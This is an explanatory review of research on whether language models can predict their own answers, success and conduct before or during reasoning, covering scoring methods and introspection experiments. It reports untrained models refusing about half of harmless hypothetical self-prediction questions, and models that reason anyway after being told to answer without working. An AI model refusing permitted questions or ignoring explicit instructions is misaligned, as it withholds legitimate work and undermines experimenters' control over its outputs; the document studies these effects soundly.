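# Can AI models predict where their own reasoning will end?

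## What a forecast of one's own reasoning is, and how it is scored

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. The length of that chain depends on the problem, and OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A forecast of the reasoning is a prediction, made before the chain of thought is complete, of how it will turn out. A good forecast could save the computation that a hopeless attempt would use, or warn a person that the coming answer needs checking.

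### From question to answer

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a reasoning model usually answers a question. The model produces a chain of thought one token at a time until it reaches a special marker that ends the thinking. It then produces the answer in the same way, using both the question and the chain of thought. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One unlikely token near the beginning can change the rest of the chain, so the same model may reason differently and reach different answers when given the same question twice.

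For this reason the thing to forecast is often a distribution over answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it for any point in the reasoning. After the first k tokens of the chain, the probability of final answer a is

p_k(a) = Σ_c p(c | question, first k tokens) × p(a | question, first k tokens, c),

where the sum runs over every way c in which the chain could continue. At k = 0 the model has written nothing, and p_0 is the distribution that a forecaster working from the bare question should try to match. Nobody can carry out the sum, since the possible continuations are far too many. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate it instead: they let the model continue many times from the same point and count the answers.

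Suppose a model answers 18 in seven runs out of ten and 12 in the other three. The best forecast is 70% for 18 and 30% for 12. A forecaster that names 18 with certainty will be wrong three times in ten, even with perfect self-knowledge. Chance also affects whether a single run ends in the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a run a "stochastic miss" if it ends in a wrong answer although the right one was still the most probable at the end of the reasoning. They call it a "fragile success" if it ends in the right answer although that answer was not the most probable at that point. Experimenters who score forecasts against one run per question count some of this luck as forecasting error.

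### What to forecast, and how to obtain the forecast

Experiments on self-prediction test three kinds of forecast. A model may predict the answer it will give, such as 18 or option A. It may predict whether its answer will be correct. It may also predict how it will behave, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Predicting the answer and predicting success are easy to confuse, but either is possible without the other. A model may be certain to answer 12 when 12 is wrong, so a perfect forecast of the answer doesn't show whether the model will succeed. Or the activations may contain a reasonable estimate that a competition problem is too hard for the model, but no information about the number it will eventually write down. Success also depends on the correct answer, which is a fact outside the model, whereas the model's answer and conduct depend only on what the model does.

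The main problem with scoring forecasts of conduct is that reasoning may change conduct very little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared responses with and without thinking and labelled each prompt by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. The label stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. A forecast that repeated the label from the responses without thinking would therefore have been right most of the time. High accuracy in predicting conduct is weak evidence of foresight until we know how accurate that simpler forecast is.

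There are also three ways to get a forecast from a model. The most direct is a self-forecast, in which the model is asked for a prediction and answers in words. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ask models, among other things, to predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in a response they have not yet written. A simpler version is to ask whether the model knows the answer to a question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a prompt that restricts the model to "yes" if it knows the answer and is sure of it, or "no" otherwise. The reply can be inconsistent with what the model does when asked the question directly. One model in that work correctly named lignite when asked for a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question.

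To force an answer, the experimenter cuts the chain of thought short, appends the marker that ends the thinking, sometimes with a short interrupting phrase, and records the answer the model then gives. If the cut comes before the first token, the model answers without reasoning. The experimenter treats the early answer as a forecast of the final one, though the model is not asked about the future and makes no prediction itself. The advantage of this method is that the experimenter can repeat the cut at many points along the same chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the chain at the end of each reasoning step and record the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers.

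A probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at every token in every layer, rather than from its words. Researchers train the probe on activations collected from many problems, along with how each problem turned out. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell, from activations in the middle of a chain of reasoning, how far the model had got in forming its answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it or could put it into words. If a probe predicts well and the model's own forecast is poor, the model failed to use or express information present in its activations.

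None of these methods alone can establish whether the forecast relies on privileged access, meaning information the model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. To test this, experimenters have to compare the model's forecasts with those of an outside predictor.

### Scoring a forecast

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models assess their own thinking, borrows from psychology the distinction between calibration and sensitivity in confidence judgments. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a model should solve seven in ten of the problems it gives a 70% chance of solving. Sensitivity is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, and a forecaster can have either quality without the other.

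A small example shows how researchers compute the usual scores. A model looks at ten problems and, before working on them, states the probability that it will solve each one.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The average stated probability is 75%, and the model solved six problems out of ten, or 60%. Overconfidence is the difference, 15 points.

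To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the actual rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of problems. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. This equals the overconfidence only because the model was too confident in both bins. If it had been 15 points too confident in one bin and 15 points too cautious in the other, its overconfidence would have been zero, but its ECE would still have been 0.15.

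AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. In 12 pairs, the success had 90% and the failure 60%. In 10 pairs, both had the same probability, which adds 5. In the remaining 2, the failure had the higher probability. The AUROC is therefore 17 out of 24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

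A forecaster that gives 60% for all ten problems has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't help anyone pick out the problems the model will fail. A forecaster that gave 99% to every success and 98% to every failure would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. Someone who can check only the three riskiest answers needs a good ranking, while someone deciding whether a task is worth its price needs probabilities that match actual success rates.

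The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to rank problems. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model in the table scores 0.225, and the forecaster that always says 60% scores 0.24. The model does slightly better because its ability to rank problems more than offsets its poor calibration. All of these figures could easily change in a sample of ten. If the model had solved one more of its 60% problems, its calibration error would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.05.

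When the target is a distribution over answers, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and a forecast q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) × log [p(a) / q(a)],

which is zero when the two agree and grows as the forecast puts too little probability on answers that the model often gives. If a model chooses option A in 80% of its runs, a forecast of 60% for A has a divergence of about 0.09 (with natural logarithms) and a forecast of 30% one of about 0.53. The measure is not symmetric, and a forecast of zero for something that does happen makes it infinite.

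Naphade and colleagues use KL divergence to distinguish a self-forecast from a forced answer. They have a model reason about a dilemma ten times and record the distribution of its final choices, p. They then ask the model to predict its final choice without reasoning, which gives p′, and separately ask it to choose immediately, which gives p*. The forecast adds information beyond the immediate choice only if KL(p‖p′) is smaller than KL(p‖p*).

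### The first large experiment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced much of this vocabulary to the study of language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer.

To get the true values, the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They tried two forms of output. In one, the model stated its confidence in words, as a percentage. In the other, an extra output unit, trained together with the model, gave the probability at the last token of the question. Stating confidence in words brought no major gains in early experiments,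 so the published results come from the extra unit. The unit resembles a probe, but training changed the whole model, not only the readout.

On trivia questions like those in its training, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, with good calibration. Its forecasts transferred only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where they were often poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Training on three more kinds of task, none of them GSM8K, raised this to 0.752. The GSM8K result is the closest precursor to the experiments with reasoning models because the 30 sampled answers included written working, so the forecast, read at the end of the question, was about how a piece of reasoning would end.

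Kadavath and colleagues saw two ways in which such a number can mislead. First, a model might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself. When they compared two models with similar abilities, they found only a small advantage for self-prediction. They credit the second problem to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, its true success rate is about 75%, but it is not 75% sure of a fact in any ordinary sense.

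### Forecasters that solve the problem first

The added output unit could not reason before forecasting, because it gave its number as soon as the question ended. If a model that replies in words is allowed to think first, it can work out the problem and report the result as its forecast. That forecast will be very accurate, but it will show only that the model reaches similar answers on two attempts, and it will take as much computation as the reasoning it was meant to anticipate. Experimenters therefore forbid the forecaster to reason. Naphade and colleagues add an instruction to answer "immediately without any thinking" so that the model cannot simulate itself.

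The ban makes forecasting harder, and for some problems there is a theoretical limit to what the forecaster can do. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives mathematical bounds on what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can compute in a single pass. On serial tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. Adding meaningless filler tokens does not help, and neither does training a model to do the steps internally. On such tasks, a forecaster without a chain of thought cannot in general predict the answer. It could still estimate its chance of success, since recognising a problem as a long multiplication takes far less computation than multiplying. The ban should therefore reduce the accuracy of success forecasts less than that of answer forecasts.

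The ban also has to work, but models often reason anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reason when asked for a direct answer. They ran 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on mathematics and logic problems, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. In one condition, they asked for the answer alone, without working. In another, they forced a direct answer by writing its opening into the model's reply and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens.

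Requested answers were longer than 16 tokens in 43% of cases on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and in 32% on the logic and language tasks. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when models were told "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so these shares are upper limits on how often the models reasoned. A second model read a sample of the replies and found a reasoning step in 44–68% of the long ones, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones.

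The leak was large enough to affect the results. On the competition problems that models answered at length despite the request, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% when invited to reason. Models were also more likely to answer at length on harder questions, so the request failed most often on the problems where a forecast would be most useful. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with reasoning off, was the most accurate in the study. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved its accuracy by only 2.7 points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced ones.

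Ariel and colleagues studied answers, not forecasts, but a self-forecast also depends on an instruction not to reason first. Whether a model obeys probably depends on the form of the question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) strictly ordered six models to answer without reasoning and had another model check the replies for explicit inference. They found it in 0.12% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 5.39% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 62.00% of replies to open-ended ones. The questions also differed in subject, so they rewrote one set of mathematics questions in all three forms and tested a single model, with its thinking mode off but no strict order. Explicit inference appeared in 37% of yes-or-no replies, 87% of multiple-choice replies and 90% of open-ended replies. An experimenter who wants a forecast made without reasoning is therefore safer asking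 "Will you get this right, yes or no?" than "What will your answer be?"

Forcing the reply closes most of the gap but lowers accuracy. When Lei and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer for four of the models, accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.78% to 32.76%. Much of that drop presumably comes from the lack of reasoning, but some may come from the method. Models sometimes left the supplied answer box empty, reasoned inside it, or gave an answer and then revised it, and the scoring counted only the first answer. Ariel and colleagues likewise warn that starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. A forced answer may therefore differ from the final one because of the awkward format as well as because the model failed to foresee its conclusion.

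Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers, so experimenters have lost their simplest control for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI rejects the setting "none" for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that do not support the equivalent setting, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still supports it except at the two highest levels of effort. Google already prevented users from turning off thinking in the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, it warned that reasoning-style text might appear in the output even with a thinking budget of zero.

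Outsiders also cannot read what these models wrote before a forecast. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, and Anthropic returns at most a summary. Outsiders can still tell whether a model reasoned, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens and a Claude response contains a thinking block only if the model did some thinking. Claude may skip thinking when a request is simple. An experimenter can discard every forecast that came with reasoning, but the remaining forecasts will lean towards easy questions.

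## Models trained to predict their own answers

If GPT-4o predicts that it will answer 36 when asked for 9 × 4, the prediction is correct but shows no self-knowledge, since any competent model would predict the same. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test to separate such predictions from those that depend on privileged access. They fine-tuned a target model (continued its training on a small, specialised dataset) on records of its own behaviour, and called it "self-trained". They fine-tuned a different model, called "cross-trained", on the same number of records of the target's behaviour. If the self-trained model predicts the target's behaviour on new questions better than the cross-trained model does, it has presumably used information that the cross-trained model could not learn from the records.

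Binder and colleagues base their test on a definition in which a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably does not qualify as introspection, because the fact is likely to appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers did not have the full training data of the models they tested, so they assumed that many examples of a model's behaviour were a fair substitute.

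### Predicting a property of a short answer

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. None of them is a reasoning model, and they had to make their predictions without a chain of thought. A typical question begins "Suppose you were asked the following", gives a prompt such as an unfinished list of animals, and asks for the second character of the model's response. The experimenters asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the opening words and just answer the prompt. They checked each prediction against the model's actual response to the same prompt in a separate conversation.

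Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets: unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, lists of colours, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about wealth and power. The test used six other datasets: unfinished story sentences, lists of animals, lists of English words, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and two sets of dilemmas about short-term gain and survival. The models had to predict the same properties of their answers in training and testing, so the test measured transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of self-prediction. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second character of its answers about animals.

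Self-training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, it did about as well as always guessing the most common answer for each type of question. Part of the gain may come from refusing less often, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the scoring counted refusals as errors.

Comparing self-trained with cross-trained models avoids that problem, because both had learned the format. Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while the cross-trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted them with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and the cross-trained Llama predicted them with 36.6%. For GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate analysis of training-set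 size, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models also learned something about how probable their answers were, although their training examples gave only the most probable answer to each question. If a model would answer "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%, a perfect forecaster would give a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On questions of this kind, the average error in Llama's probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after self-training, but only to 21.3 for the cross-trained model. Llama showed no clear advantage in calibration on the ethical dilemmas or on which multiple-choice option it would pick.

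### Changing the behaviour to see whether the predictions follow

A self-trained model might have memorised a description of its habits. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained only prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. With more of the same fine-tuning, models lost the ability to predict their own answers.

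Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to state how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is A. All the training labels described the model's behaviour before training. They also penalised changes in its ordinary behaviour, but that behaviour still drifted a little. They then looked at cases where the old and new behaviour called for different statements and the model's statement matched one of them. Its statement matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

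The effect held even when the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Qwen's statements still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. But when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty and let the behaviour drift further, the statements matched the original model better. Self-descriptions therefore follow changes in behaviour only under some training conditions.

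### Why longer answers are harder

Most of the models in *Looking Inward* did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict a property of a long response. They failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, whether their review of a film would be positive, and how many words they would use. They also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct.

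Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation they call self-simulation. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute the next word, "Fuji", in its earlier layers and extract the second character, "u", in its later ones, all in a single pass through the network. One pass may be enough to compute a word, but a story takes hundreds of passes, each of which depends on the text produced so far.

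The mechanism is a conjecture, since the experimenters did not examine the models' internals. If the conjecture is right, the mechanism is subject to the limits on single-pass computation described in *Ceiling of a Task*, so it can't predict the conclusion of long serial reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about answers that a model could have given immediately, but provides little evidence about extended reasoning.

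The training also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary version. It improved clearly on only one part, predicting its own next tokens, which is nearly the same task it was trained on. Its score on that part rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

### The objection that self-prediction is only consistency

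Readers of the paper objected that self-prediction in language models may not show self-knowledge. The hypothetical question contains the original prompt, so the same network may simply compute the same answer twice. A pocket calculator could similarly "predict" the second digit it would display for 9 × 4 by doing the multiplication and reading off the digit. It would always be right, but few people would credit it with self-knowledge.

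Binder replied to these readers online that the models must both repeat a computation and extract a property of the result in the same pass. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggled to name a property of them. He added that if consistency were automatic, untrained models should predict themselves better than they predict others, but most showed little or no such advantage.

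Binder also argues that consistency can be a way of learning about oneself. A person who imagines facing the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would kill one person to save several, may discover something about their own values. Similarly, a model that computes which business decision it would make, and then reports that the choice favours wealth, has correctly reported one of its own tendencies. This reply accepts much of the objection and disputes only whether the result counts as introspection. That question matters little for forecasting, because a model that must first compute its answer cannot predict it in advance.

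Another weakness is that the experimenters asked the cross-trained models what "you" would answer, although the correct reply described another model. If the models tended to simulate themselves, this wording would have led them to the wrong answer, which could account for some of the gap. Binder expected thousands of training examples to remove this handicap, but says the team did not test this.

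### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model could also predict itself well without referring to itself. Suppose Llama ignores the word "you" and predicts whatever answer seems most natural. That is usually the answer Llama would give, so it will predict Llama better than GPT-4o does. A model nearly identical to Llama would do just as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard by requiring a model's reports to fit its own internal probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model.

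They tested 21 open-weight models without any fine-tuning, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and the other not, they measured a model's direct preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference again from the probabilities of the two possible replies. With privileged access, the stated preferences of model A should follow the direct preferences of A more closely than those of its near-twin B.

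Across 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. They found the same with word prediction, including on strings of random words, which have no correct continuation.

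This doesn't refute the fine-tuning experiments, because Binder's models also showed little self-knowledge before training. But it raises the question of whether a model very similar to Llama, trained on the same records, would have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did. Comparing Llama with GPT-4o can't settle this, because the two models are too different.

### Requiring self-knowledge to be cheap

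Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add a condition about computation to the definition of introspection. A model must learn about its internal state through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to a looser proposal, by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, that a model introspects whenever an internal state causes it to describe that state correctly. Under that proposal, a patient who reads their temperature off a thermometer would be introspecting about their fever. The condition about computation suits forecasts of reasoning, because anyone with access to a model can find out its answer by running it. By this standard, a model's forecast of its own answer counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any outside prediction that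 uses no more computation.

Their experiment concerned sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models from Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered high, and when told to write a factual one, they nearly always answered low, whatever the true setting. The models did no better than chance, and no better than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence.

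Temperature is hard for a model to infer, however, because the software normally applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can only infer the setting from the text already written. But the model's upcoming answer depends on the network's own computations, so a failure to infer temperature is weak evidence that models can't predict their answers.

### Why later comparisons disagree

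Two later studies compared self-trained and cross-trained models on counterfactual questions, which ask how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt were different. They tested nearly the same pair of models but got opposite results.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model trained to predict its own answers did much better than a different model trained to predict them. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. The predicting model had to say whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the answer would then be. Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict Qwen's answers, got both right 58.1% of the time.

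Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports the concern about closely related models. They trained several models to describe what individual features in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Two close relatives of the target, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. On this task, the advantage came from similarity to the target. The main comparison on hints included no close relative of Qwen, so it can't show whether the same was true there.

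*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. An AI agent searched a model's responses for anything unexpected, then edited the prompt and sampled new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Each experiment yielded a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

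Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same number of questions about the other model. On more than 1,300 new questions about each target model, the other model was as accurate as the target itself. All four predictors came close to or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcripts without any training on the targets. A different model could therefore reach about the same accuracy from the text alone.

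| Test | What to predict | Target's answer visible to the predictor? | Lead of the self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, short answers (Llama 70B and GPT-4o) | A property such as the second character | No | 13–17 points |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" (Llama 70B) | Whether a challenge would change the answer | Yes | −2 points |
| Li and colleagues, hints | Whether and how removing a hint would change the answer | No | 25 points |
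| Karvonen and colleagues, prompt edits | Whether an edit would change the behaviour | Yes | None |

In these four tests, the self-trained model led only when the predictor could not see the target's answer. Whether the answer was visible may therefore explain much of the difference in results. If the answer is hidden, the predictor must first work out what it would be, which the target can do by running its own computation. If the answer is visible, the cross-trained model does not need that step. The "Are you sure?" test is a useful comparison because it used the same method and two of the same models as the main experiment. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when challenged with 74.5% accuracy, but the cross-trained GPT-4o reached 76.5%.

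The tests also differ in their answers, which were single letters in the hint experiment but usually longer passages of free text in the test by Karvonen and colleagues. A model can't simulate such passages in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues offer two further explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is wide-ranging, because a predictor must first learn the target's general habits. Hiding the target's responses in their test would help to distinguish these explanations.

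### Looking for computation shared by deciding and reporting

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for evidence inside the network. They call a report introspective only if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes. By this definition, using the same computation twice is part of what makes a report introspective, whereas the consistency objection treats it as a reason for doubt.

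Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Five hidden weights, for attributes such as noise and price, determined each character's choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which it had not been trained to do. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

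To compare the two stages, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules for new characters, with one module in each pair on top of the early model and the other on the later one. They estimated how much each part of a module contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is unreliable.

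Guo and colleagues found a related sign in their models by copying activations from one prompt into another. The copying's effects on a model's answers and on its statements had a correlation of 0.89 in the model whose statements followed its changing behaviour, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

However, shared computation does not establish privileged access. Atkinson and colleagues recovered the weights behind the model's choices by fitting a simple statistical model to 16 decisions per character. A report can therefore come from the process it describes and still give an observer no information that a few examples of the model's behaviour would not.

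## Predicting a verdict before thinking it through

A model may be able to compute a one-word answer in a single pass, but a hard moral choice can take hundreds of words of reasoning. In one task from Introspect-Bench, a set of tests by Naphade and colleagues, a model reads an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and predicts, without reasoning first, how strongly it will favour each action after reasoning.

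### Three answers to the same dilemma

Naphade and colleagues combined six moral conflicts, such as truth versus harm, with five kinds of relationship, five settings and five complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three models then gave the probability that they would choose each action, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the models disagreed strongly. For example, a dilemma would barely qualify if two models gave action A a probability of 80% and the third gave it 15%.

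As before, p is the model's verdict after reasoning, p′ is its forecast of that verdict, and p* is its immediate answer. Each consists of a probability for each action. For p′, the model is told that it is about to solve the dilemma by detailed reasoning but must not start, and is asked what probabilities its "future self" will give. For p*, it is asked only for the probabilities.

Suppose the model ends up at 90% for action A, so p = (0.9, 0.1). Its immediate answer was an even split and its forecast was (0.7, 0.3). With natural logarithms, the divergences are

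KL(p‖p*) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL(p‖p′) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.23 − 0.11 = 0.12.

The forecast is closer to the eventual verdict than the immediate answer is, so in this case asking the model to look ahead drew out something the immediate answer left out.

Naphade and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found that the average divergence was much lower for the forecast than for the immediate answer. They varied the reasoning effort behind p from none to the highest setting and show the averages in a chart, without stating the values. They conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason, even when it differs considerably from their first reaction.

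### How hedging can look like foresight

KL divergence penalises confident mistakes very heavily, which leaves room for another explanation. Suppose the model's verdict after reasoning is p = (0.7, 0.3), but its immediate answer was (0.99, 0.01). Then

KL(p‖p*) = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.01) = −0.24 + 1.02 = 0.78.

Replacing the immediate answer with (0.5, 0.5) lowers the divergence to 0.08. This removes nine-tenths of the error, even though an even split favours neither action and contains no information about the verdict.

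A few cases like this could produce the whole result, because the average divergence has no upper limit. If the immediate answer had been 99.9% instead of 99%, the divergence would have been 1.46 instead of 0.78, although the two answers mean almost the same in practice. The choice of dilemmas probably makes this worse, because extreme first answers tend to score worse than cautious ones on questions where capable models give opposite answers. The forecasting prompt may also lead models to give less extreme numbers, because it asks them to predict the future.

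Naphade and colleagues do not report how a constant forecast of 50% would have scored, so their result could reflect hedging rather than foresight. A stricter control would move every immediate answer towards 50% by the same proportion, chosen on a separate set of dilemmas. If p′ still had a lower divergence than these adjusted answers, the forecasts would contain information that the adjustment alone can't supply.

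It would also help to look separately at the dilemmas where reasoning strengthens or reverses the immediate answer, because hedging moves a probability towards 50% and never past it. Hedging therefore can't explain the first example above, where the immediate answer was an even split and the forecast leaned the right way, or a forecast that favours A when the immediate answer favours B.

A further control would separate the effect of asking the model to look ahead from the effect of the other wording. The forecasting prompt is longer than the direct one and tells the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model". Such differences can affect moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four reasoning models changed between 17.2% and 22.9% of their verdicts when the experimenters varied the presentation. For example, researchers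 could test an equally long prompt that asks what a thoughtful adviser would conclude, to see how much of the gap between p′ and p* comes from the wording.

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes an experiment on a related ability that did include controls of this kind. In its "Second Chance Game", a model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before. The experimenters tell it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and ask for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Several models changed their answers more often in this game than in a control where a neutral message said the earlier response had been "lost in transmission".

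The experimenters then checked whether added randomness could explain the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 spread their probabilities over the options more widely in the game than in the original test, so randomness may account for their success. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o spread theirs less widely, which counts against that explanation for them.

### Other models' forecasts and the attention analysis

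Even a forecast that beat every hedge might rest on general knowledge of how language models reason about ethics. To test for privileged access, Naphade and colleagues compared each model's predictions of itself with other models' predictions of it. Self-prediction was better overall, with p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an advantage about 2% of the time. (This p is a significance level, not the distribution above.)

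However, the figure combines results from four tasks. Besides the dilemmas, the models predicted single words of their own responses, identified which of several similar questions had produced a response, and guessed a secret word from clues they had written themselves. A model can be good at recognising its own clues without being able to predict a moral verdict.

The results for the dilemmas alone are less favourable. The table of scores lists self-prediction at 68.69% and Llama 3.3 70B at 70.29%. It doesn't define these rows, but they probably mean that Llama predicted the models' verdicts slightly better overall than the models predicted their own. GPT-5.2, which made the striking forecasts, is not on the list of models for these comparisons, so it may have no advantage over an outside predictor.

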